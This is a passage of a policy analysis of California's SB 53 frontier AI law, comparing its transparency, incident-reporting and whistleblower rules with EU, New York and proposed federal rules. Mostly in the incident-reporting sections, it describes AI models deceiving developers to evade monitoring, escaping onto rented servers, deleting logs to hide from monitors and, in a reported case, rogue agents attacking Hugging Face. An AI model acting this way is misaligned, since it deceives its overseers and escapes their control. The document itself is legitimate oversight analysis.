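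The Code is stricter about what the framework must contain. It usually requires companies to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to estimate when they will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Updates must come with a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but it doesn't require measurable thresholds or forecasts. European officials may therefore receive a more informative framework than the one the public can read under SB 53, but the European public may see only a summary, or nothing.

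The European public can also learn about models from outside evaluators. Unless the exemption applies, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. As long as the evaluators follow certain rules, a signatory can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and how much those evaluators were involved.

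### One framework, item by item

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* is useful to compare with the statute because Stelling and colleagues gave it the best mark of any company for risk modelling and one of the worst for governance. They graded it before SB 53 took effect, so its gaps were not violations of the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Meta has since weakened at least one commitment. The table relies on Stelling and colleagues' grading for what the framework discloses and for most of what it lacks.

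| Subject in SB 53 | What a reader learns | What a reader must take on trust | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities (topic 2) | The outcomes Meta wants to prevent, with threat scenarios for each; one outcome is a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network | That the scenarios cover the likeliest routes to a catastrophe | Probability or severity scores; more than a partial statement of how much risk Meta would accept |
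| Choice of risks to assess (also topic 2) | The criteria for including a risk | That Meta applied the criteria consistently | Why the excluded risks fail the criteria; a process for finding new kinds of risk |
| Safeguards (topic 3) | Relatively detailed commitments to monitor models after release | That the monitoring would catch misuse in time | Much of the detail that the graders looked for; Meta scored 20% for risk treatment |
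| Internal governance (topic 9) | Rather little; Meta scored 15% | That managers follow the process when a launch is at stake | A senior executive with specific responsibility for risk |

The threat scenarios are informative because they are specific enough to dispute. A security expert can argue that the one about the corporate network is too narrow, or that models can already carry it out. A promise to keep risk at an "acceptable" level is much harder to dispute, and Stelling and colleagues found such language in many frameworks. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

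SB 53 would not necessarily fill the last column. It requires companies to describe their governance practices and provide thresholds, but not to have a chief risk officer or provide probabilities. Meta could probably comply while leaving most of these gaps open, although it would have to say something about each of the ten topics.

System cards have different gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to report an extensive range of tests on their main models, so readers usually learn which tests a company ran and the scores. But companies often said little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine the model before release.

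No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. If a model has already seen the questions in a safety test, its good behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. SB 53 requires large developers to report results and the extent of outside involvement, but it does not specifically require them to report methods or overlap, so a transparency report could omit both and still comply.

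### Scoring what companies disclose

Wan and colleagues' 2025 index scores 13 companies solely on disclosure, using 100 indicators that range from training data and computing power to how people use the finished model. The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

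The average fell sharply from 58 in 2024, probably in part because the researchers changed their method. They revised many of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Every company scored in 2024 had submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Some of the decline was a real loss of openness. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

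A high score on this index reflects how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. Companies earn credit for reporting how they treat data workers, how much energy they use and who their biggest business customers are. This information is worth having, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. A company that honestly disclosed that its model was dangerous would also, rightly, score higher than one that said nothing about a safe model.

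Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored what companies promise in their frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and graded 12 frameworks on each. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company, at 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a potential conflict of interest.

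These percentages are low, and a score of 100% would mean matching an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice. A better comparison is 54%, the score a company would get by copying its rivals' best existing answer to each criterion. Most companies could triple their scores this way, but only if they can read their rivals' frameworks, which is an argument for publishing them.

The study is limited because it grades documents. It would give a low score to a company with careful engineers and a sparse framework, and a high score to one that wrote excellent promises and ignored them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without independent audits. They also checked whether a company had a process but not whether the process was good, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that it had set far too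 high.

The AI Safety Index comes closest to grading safety itself. For its summer 2026 edition, an independent panel gave nine companies American-style grades in six areas. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 out of 4), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). The panel gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. eWeek adds that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

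The panel also lacks an inspector's access to the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that for the previous edition, in December 2025, its members used public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies. A company that publishes little and ignores the survey gives the panel little to credit, so the safety grades probably reflect disclosure in part. The grades are also the judgements of a panel convened by a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, which openly wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

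Ratings of Meta and Google DeepMind differ depending on what each study counts. Stelling and colleagues score Meta slightly higher, at 21% to 20%, because its framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index ranks Google DeepMind third and Meta fourth, and AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that these other ratings also consider things like safety research and model cards. Someone deciding which company to trust with a dangerous model would probably care more about those than about the framework's wording, but SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework as written.

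## What do regulators receive that the public does not?

SB 53 requires developers to send two kinds of document that the public can't read to Cal OES, California's emergency services agency. Large developers file summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. The agency's reporting system wasn't ready when the law took effect. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* referred company lawyers to the contact details on the agency's website in the meantime. By August, developers and members of the public could file through a secure portal, described on the agency's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

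### Summaries of internal use

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Transparency reports cover only released models, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. For example, a company might use an unreleased model for six months to write much of the code for its successor. If the company assessed whether the model could sabotage that work, Cal OES should get a summary of that assessment.

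As with transparency reports, a company has to summarise only the assessments it has done, so a company that commits to very little in its framework may have nothing to send. The law does not specify whether such a company must tell Cal OES that it has nothing to send.

The default schedule is every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable" one if it informs Cal OES in writing. The text in AGORA neither defines "reasonable" nor gives Cal OES express power to reject a schedule. Suppose a company files every January, starts using a new model in-house in February and releases it in September. The public could read the transparency report four months before Cal OES received a summary of the risks from in-house use. The developer must also send written updates "as appropriate", which might inform Cal OES sooner, but the developer would first judge whether an update was appropriate.

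SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies of developers' records.

Business groups objected even to the summaries. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that quarterly filing was unnecessary, and that criminals or foreign governments might steal the filings from Cal OES. They quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The quoted passage advises disclosing specific vulnerabilities carefully, and warning those who can fix them before anyone else. That advice seems to support confidential filing. The concern about theft is fairer, since frank risk summaries from several leading AI companies would be valuable to thieves.

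### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, a term it defines narrowly. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | An event that would probably not count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or tampering with them | Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | A foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the world's most capable model but has not yet hurt anyone with them |
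| A catastrophic risk that comes to pass | Harm results from a risk that meets the statutory definition | A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that does $200 million of damage |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | A model escapes and runs on rented servers for a week before engineers find it |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model lies to its monitors during a test built to find out whether it would |

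According to the committee, legislators limited some of the categories in the definition to events that actually result in harm, as part of a set of amendments meant to satisfy opponents. The result is strangest for stolen weights. A thief can remove the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely, and the developer can't take it back. Yet the developer wouldn't have to tell Cal OES about the theft unless it led to a death or an injury, which might be years later.

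It is unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has come to pass. The definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, but the incident category refers only to "harm" from such a risk. If an attack caused $200 million in damage, a developer's lawyers could argue that it fell below the threshold, so no catastrophic risk had come to pass. The Attorney General could reply that the risk was catastrophic even if the damage turned out smaller. A fall in share value doesn't count as damage on either reading.

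CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) leaves out the deception category when it describes the law's "high bar". This category relies heavily on the developer's own judgement. Suppose an AI agent deletes a log of its actions. If the engineers conclude it was tidying up files, they have nothing to report. If they conclude it was hiding from its monitors, they still have to decide whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. The innocent explanation is more convenient for the company, and no outsider sees the evidence.

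Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 required state agencies to recommend changes to the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), one aim was to add loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face to the definition. This suggests that his office doubted whether the existing wording covered them.

A wider definition would also have drawbacks. Developers run AI agents on an enormous number of tasks, so if every small evasion counted, Cal OES might receive thousands of trivial reports. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that adverse events are hard to define and that governments may lack the resources to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, lists how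 to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. One of its contributors now works at Cal OES, so the agency has at least some specialist help.

### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to Cal OES after "discovering" it. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, and Mondaq advises companies to define it themselves. If an engineer notices strange behaviour on 1 June and the security team confirms an incident on 20 June, the report could be due on 16 June or 5 July.

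The report can be short. Cal OES's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require the developer to identify the cause or describe steps taken to prevent a repeat. Developers may amend the report when they learn more but don't have to. The business groups' complaint that a company might not have all the facts within 15 days is probably true, but the company needs very few of them to complete the form.

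When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The developer doesn't have to tell Cal OES that quickly and still has up to 15 days after discovering the incident to report it there. The committee gave the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped develop a bioweapon.

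However, the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and on a plain reading the committee's example might not be one. Nobody has been harmed if the weapon hasn't been released, and the model may have helped without deceiving its developer. The example doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories, so the 24-hour deadline might not apply until people started falling ill. A sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to, but SB 53's emergency rule seems not to cover the case it was meant for.

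Members of the public can report incidents as well. Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, because each group sees things the other doesn't. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital might know about the harm before the agent's developer did. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so the hospital has no guarantee that anyone will read its report.

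### Who can read the filings

The Public Records Act normally lets Californians request documents that an agency holds, but SB 53's exemption from the Act also includes reports from covered employees. The exemption applies to the state's copies. SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own filing, so a company that calls a filing secret could still release it, perhaps after removing technical details.

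Even within Cal OES, only staff with a "specific need to know" may see reports about internal use. The agency must also protect those reports from unauthorised access, which partly addresses the business groups' worry about theft.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may, but need not, pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list of recipients leaves out foreign regulators, so Cal OES has no express authority to warn the EU's AI Office about a model used in Europe.

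Cal OES's power to share reports under SB 53 does not cover the summaries about internal use. If three companies independently reported in these summaries that their unreleased models could evade monitoring, it is unclear whether the agency could show the summaries to the Governor or to federal evaluators. It might have authority under a more general law, or it might be able to describe the problem without handing over the documents. But on the text of SB 53, fewer officials can read these summaries than the other reports, even though the summaries cover the least visible models.

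### The annual count

The public should eventually get some statistics. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Cal OES listed no such reports on its reporting page in August 2026, before any were due.

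SB 53 requires the agencies to send their annual reports to politicians. It doesn't expressly require them to publish the reports, although the committee expected them to. The exemption from the Public Records Act doesn't mention the reports, so anyone should be able to request them.

Cal OES may publish little more than the number of incidents in each category, because so few companies train frontier models that it will be hard to describe an incident without identifying the developer. If the agency wrote that a model had deceived its developer during an internal coding project in April, people in the industry might quickly guess which company it was. A count of zero would be particularly hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing went wrong, that things went wrong in ways the definition of an incident excludes, or that a company broke the law by failing to report.

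The annual reports also don't have to cover the risk summaries about internal use, even in aggregate. The public may learn how many incidents developers reported, but has no way under SB 53 to learn how many companies filed risk summaries or how many found something worrying.

### Fuller reports in Brussels

Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it, and each model report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send the report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. It can redact passages only where national security law requires it. The model report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, documents its tests and safeguards, and includes available reports from outside evaluators.

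For a released model, Cal OES has only the published documents, so a European official may know much more about it than a Californian one.

California may receive more information than the European Commission about unreleased models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the AI Act's computing threshold, but it submits the full report around the time of release. California's summaries, due every three months by default, cover models that a company may use in-house and never sell. Purely internal research models may fall outside the European rules, which mostly apply to models on the market.

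The Code has different deadlines for different harms. A company must send an initial report within:

- two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is injured. A single death is enough for the ten-day category, whether or not it was part of a catastrophe. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The reports must include an analysis of the root cause. Cal OES might receive only one paragraph about the same event, with no follow-up.

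In the EU, the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain from companies, and the EU's founding treaties forbid them to disclose professional secrets even after they leave their jobs. These protections are slightly less absolute than California's, because the EU's general rules on access to documents require an institution to consider whether an overriding public interest favours disclosure before it withholds a document to protect a company's commercial interests, while SB 53's exemption has no such test.

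### Federal testing before release

The federal government gets its information through agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate five leading companies' models before release. CAISI's staff can test the models themselves, which could teach them more than reading a company's summary of its own tests. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw or offer less access if it disliked the results.

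The public hears about these tests when the agency or the company decides to publish information about them. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published results of tests it ran with its British counterpart on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. Companies can also describe government testing in their system cards. A journalist who requested unpublished results under the federal Freedom of Information Act would probably be refused, because the Act exempts confidential commercial information, and companies' test results often qualify.

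CAISI's access also doesn't replace incident reports. A test before release shows how a model behaved over a few days or weeks under agreed conditions. If the model later deceives its developer, no federal law requires the company to report it, as Random Lengths News pointed out in September. Cal OES could pass a report filed in California to CAISI, but it doesn't have to.

### Does the secrecy do any good?

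California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access to official records. SB 53's one-sentence justification, about public safety and incident response, is clearly right for some filings. For example, if a model had found a way into a water company's control system and the company hadn't yet fixed the flaw, publishing the incident report would show other attackers where to look.

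The legislature's reason supports some secrecy, but less than the law provides. The danger passes once the company fixes the flaw, but the exemption never expires. It also covers entire documents, including harmless passages. The Public Records Act already allows an agency to withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure, and it generally requires the agency to release any parts that it can reasonably separate. Without the special exemption, Cal OES could probably have withheld the dangerous parts of a report and released the rest.

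A better argument for a blanket exemption is that companies will write more if they know in advance that rivals, journalists and opposing lawyers won't read their filings. Under a case-by-case rule, a cautious lawyer would draft every filing as if a judge might release it. SB 53 only partly removes this caution, because the Attorney General, who can sue over violations, may also see incident reports. A developer that admits to skipping a safeguard could be giving the state evidence for a fine. The United States has aviation safety reports sent to NASA instead of the aviation regulator partly to avoid this problem.

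Outsiders can't read the filings made under SB 53, so it is hard to know whether they have been frank. An investigation of OpenAI provides some evidence from outside those filings that regulators can learn much more than companies publish. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the investigation in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the state has not proved its allegations in court. OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that its response to the Hugging Face attack was "extensive and transparent", and objected that the suit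 singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

If the figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents that the investigators knew about. This supports giving regulators information that companies won't publish. But OpenAI gave the higher figure to investigators who were already looking into a notorious attack, so it may be a poor guide to what companies volunteer in routine filings. The public learned the higher figure only because the state sued. If Bonta's office had closed the investigation quietly, outsiders might still believe that the total was 27.

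SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to act on them. Suppose a company reports that a model has been deceiving it. Cal OES might alert the Governor and press the company to rebuild its monitoring, or it might read the report and file it. The public could not tell which had happened, because the annual report has to cover incidents but not the agency's response to them. Secrecy therefore protects officials as well as companies, since the public cannot criticise officials for ignoring a warning it does not know they received.

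Most of the changes now under discussion would give the state more information but the public little more. The expert panel convened under Newsom's September order issued its recommendations in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel wants companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Independent verifiers would test models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then check a company's summaries against independent evidence, which they mostly can't do now. Cal OES would also have to investigate after any emergency shutdown and update its safety guidance. The recommendations need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised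 to work quickly with the Legislature on what he calls "full incident reporting". None of the proposals CalMatters lists would let the public read an individual report.

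## Whom do whistleblower laws protect, and for reporting what?

Before reporting a dangerous AI model, an employee would need to check five things in a whistleblower law: whether it covers her job, whether it covers this kind of problem, whom she can tell, how sure she has to be, and what she can recover if the company punishes her. A serious gap in any one of these can make the law useless to her, even if the rest of it is generous.

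The table compares California's SB 53 with four other laws that AI workers might rely on. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw) protects employees in every industry. New York's equivalent is section 740 of its Labor Law. The table omits Illinois's new clause because it protects covered employees, as SB 53 does.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | How sure they must be | What they can get |
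|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; any breach of the transparency act | The Attorney General, a federal authority, superiors, covered colleagues with power to act | Reasonable cause to believe | Court orders and legal fees; the text doesn't mention damages |
| California section 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of federal or state law, or of a local rule | Any government or law enforcement agency, superiors, colleagues with power to act | Reasonable cause to believe | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
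| New York section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A breach of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| Federal S. 1792 (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law; a failure to respond appropriately to a danger; weak security around advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues with power to act | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
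| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Almost anyone who learns of the problem through work | A breach of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; in some cases the public | Reasonable grounds to believe | Depends on the member state |

### Who counts as a covered employee?

SB 53's whistleblower clause protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people this covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a narrow reading that includes only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk, and a broad one that includes everyone with some responsibility for information security.

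The broad reading depends on a small difference between two definitions. Developers must report stolen model weights to Cal OES only if the theft leads to death or injury, but the definition in SB 53's whistleblower clause also includes thefts that lead to loss of property. People who guard the weights arguably address the risk of such a theft, so they may count as covered employees even though they never test a model for dangerous capabilities.

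LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to be covered. But an employee would want more certainty before risking her job, and she might get it only from a judge after the company had fired her.

An employee also needs to know whether her employer has used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. The list is probably longer now, but an outside lawyer advising her still might not be able to check whether her employer qualifies.

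A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower clause is a little wider than the rest of SB 53 on this point, because the danger can come from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including one too small to count as a frontier model. The employee can also report any breach of the transparency act, such as a skipped test that the company's framework requires, an unreported incident or a misleading public statement about risk. LawAI points out that employees can now safely correct what companies publish about their frameworks, as long as they do so through the authorities.

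The definition of catastrophic risk severely limits the first ground. LawAI observes that, read literally, it excludes a risk of 49 deaths, and even a risk of hundreds of deaths if they would happen separately instead of in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model would carry it out without meaningful human supervision, so an employee who feared that criminals would direct the model in a huge attack would need another ground.

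### Does someone have to get hurt first?

The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that SB 53 gives weaker protection than the laws for aviation, cars and railways, partly because it applies only after harm has occurred. Its comparison table marks people who report before any harm as "not protected" under SB 53.

Under the text in AGORA, a covered employee can report a danger before it causes harm. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose" a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk. An evaluator who finds that an unreleased model can help someone make a nerve agent can therefore report it before anyone makes any. Employees can also report a breach of the transparency act that causes no harm, such as a late transparency report on a model that turns out to be harmless.

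The article partly acknowledges this by including employees who predict a catastrophe among those the law protects. The mistake probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, since three of the four kinds require actual harm. That definition determines which incidents developers must report and which employees are covered, but it doesn't limit what covered employees can report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told the paper he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm, and the law's text supports that reading.

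Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the paper that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it, not proof. Rosenberg still has a point, because the employee must have some reason to think the danger could harm more than 50 people rather than, say, 30. That could be very hard to estimate for a new kind of model, and a cautious lawyer might advise the employee to keep quiet.

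The paper's claim is nearly right for smaller harms. Suppose an employee believes that a model might escape its developer's control and kill five people. SB 53 doesn't count that as a catastrophic risk, so her warning isn't protected unless the company has also broken a law. If the model does escape, someone dies and the developer doesn't report the incident, SB 53 would protect her for reporting that breach, but only after the death.

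### The employees SB 53 leaves out

The Public Press's other criticism, that SB 53 covers too few people, is much stronger. The clause excludes most ordinary staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. Earlier drafts covered contractors and board members, but amendments in September 2025 removed them. According to the paper, contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

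Employees not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower clause can still rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves. Section 1102.5 now protects more safety reports because SB 53 made many safety failures breaches of state law. A product engineer who learns that her company lied about a model's test results can now report a violation, whereas in 2024 the lie might not have been illegal. She can also report it to any government agency, while SB 53's own clause covers a shorter list of recipients.

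Section 1102.5 also protects some people whom SB 53's own clause doesn't mention. Under it, an employer can't punish an employee for refusing to take part in something illegal, or for being related to a whistleblower. If a researcher reported a violation and her husband worked for the same company, section 1102.5 would protect him too. He would lack that protection only if she had reported a danger that broke no law. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not protecting family members, and in that case the omission could matter, particularly in San Francisco, where both members of a couple may work in AI.

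Section 1102.5 doesn't protect an engineer who reports a danger that involves no legal violation. It also doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's clause has no such exception, so an engineer who sent the state a confidential test report might have a weaker claim than an evaluator who sent the same one. Federal law shields people from trade-secret lawsuits when they confidentially report a suspected violation to officials, but it doesn't clearly stop an employer from firing them.

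The third gap is contractors. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time could argue in court that she is an employee. Some temporary workers have a simpler argument, because section 1102.5 counts certain companies that use agency workers as employers, but a genuine freelancer can't make either argument.

### Broader protection in New York and Congress

New York's section 740 has neither of SB 53's main restrictions. It covers individual contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person is covered. Employees must normally try to raise the problem with their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include some imminent dangers.

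The RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower clause therefore matters less than one might expect. AI workers would have been worse off if New York had copied California's clause and made it their only protection. But section 740 applies to jobs in New York, and most of the leading American AI companies are based around San Francisco.

S. 1792 would extend similar protection to the whole country. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compares the bill with SB 53, gives the example of an employee who had warned early on that chatbots can induce emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. The harm would probably not have been a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it would have been a substantial and specific danger to public health. Under the bill's text, workers could also report security failures that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, even if no theft had occurred.

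The bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, instead of reports of the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call this unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that the whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

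That may overstate the burden, since the bill also protects people who reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation. An employee would only have to prove that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate. The phrase causes more trouble when an employee first warns of a danger, because the company has not yet had time to respond badly. If an evaluator tells her manager about a danger on the morning she discovers it and is fired that afternoon, the company's lawyers could argue that she hadn't reported a failure. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, which would solve the problem.

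### The European directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so procedures and penalties vary.

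The AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Unlike New York's law, the Directive doesn't cover reports of a danger that involves no breach, but the difference may be small in practice. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that knows its model is dangerous and does little about it has probably already broken the law.

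The AI Office has had its own reporting tool since November 2025. People can report anonymously, and the office can send them follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The author notes in Gitau and colleagues' analysis describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. Karl Koch, one of the authors, advised the office while it was planning the channel. The AI Act's article protecting whistleblowers did not apply until August 2026, so anyone who reported before then had to rely on anonymity or on some other EU law that the company had also broken.

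Employees in California can also use the tool, but doing so may be risky. Section 1102.5 protects reports of breaches of American federal, state and local rules, and SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign regulator, so a researcher in San Francisco who told the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act might be protected by neither. The Directive might not help her either, because an American court would probably apply American employment law to an American job. She would be safer reporting the same facts in California as a breach of SB 53, if they amounted to one.

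### Three workers and one dangerous model

Suppose a large developer is about to release a new model. In tests, it gave expert-level help with making and releasing a nerve agent, and its safeguards often failed. Managers saw the results and decided to go ahead. Nobody has been hurt, and the company's published framework doesn't forbid the release.

Three people have seen the results, and each reasonably believes that the model could kill hundreds of people in a single attack. They are a risk evaluator on the safety team, a product engineer who builds the chat interface, and an independent contractor who wrote some of the test questions. Each reports this concern to an official allowed by the relevant law.

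The table shows whether each law would protect them in this case, and in a second case where the company also skipped a test it had promised in its framework. It assumes that they work wherever the law applies and that S. 1792 has passed.

| Law | Risk evaluator | Product engineer | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Danger and skipped test | Neither, unless a court reads "covered employee" very broadly | Neither |
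| California section 1102.5 | Skipped test only | Skipped test only | Neither |
| New York section 740 | Danger; also the skipped test once RAISE starts in January 2027 | Same | Same |
| Federal S. 1792 | Danger, if going ahead was not an appropriate response; the skipped test only as part of that danger | Same | Same |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Probably both, as breaches of the AI Act | Same | Same |

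In California, whether the report is protected depends on which of the three makes it, even though they know the same facts and the danger is the same. Who makes the report does not matter in New York, in Europe or under the federal bill.

The California engineer has the best chance of protection if she reports that the company has broken a promise in its safety framework. If the framework requires a chemical-weapons test before every release, she can report a skipped test. If it only promises testing "as appropriate", skipping a test may not violate it, so a vague framework can leave many of a company's employees with nothing they can safely report.

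The California contractor has no protection under either state law, whether or not the company skipped the test. She could tell the evaluator, but she would have to rely on the evaluator to report it.

An employee of an outside testing firm can be even worse off. She might know that the developer had published only its best results, but Gitau and colleagues explain that on a plain reading S. 1792 wouldn't protect her against the developer either, because she works for the testing firm. They want the law to cover anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. The European Directive already covers people who work for a company's contractors.

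### Whom can they tell?

Even the evaluator can lose her protection by reporting to the wrong person or agency. SB 53 doesn't list Cal OES among the recipients of protected reports. If she reported a skipped test through Cal OES's public portal, section 1102.5 would still protect her, because Cal OES is a government agency. But if she used the portal to report a danger that broke no law, she might have no protection.

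Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also questions whether the list's "federal authority" includes a member of Congress, and whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The latter term almost certainly means California's, since under SB 53 covered employees can use a hotline that the state's Attorney General runs. The question about Congress is harder, but S. 1792 would settle it by expressly naming members and committees of Congress.

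SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or posts her concerns online. It bans only those agreements that stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients on its list, so a company can still forbid them to talk to the press. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion article by two lawyers from a whistleblower firm, overstates the law when it credits SB 53 with banning agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

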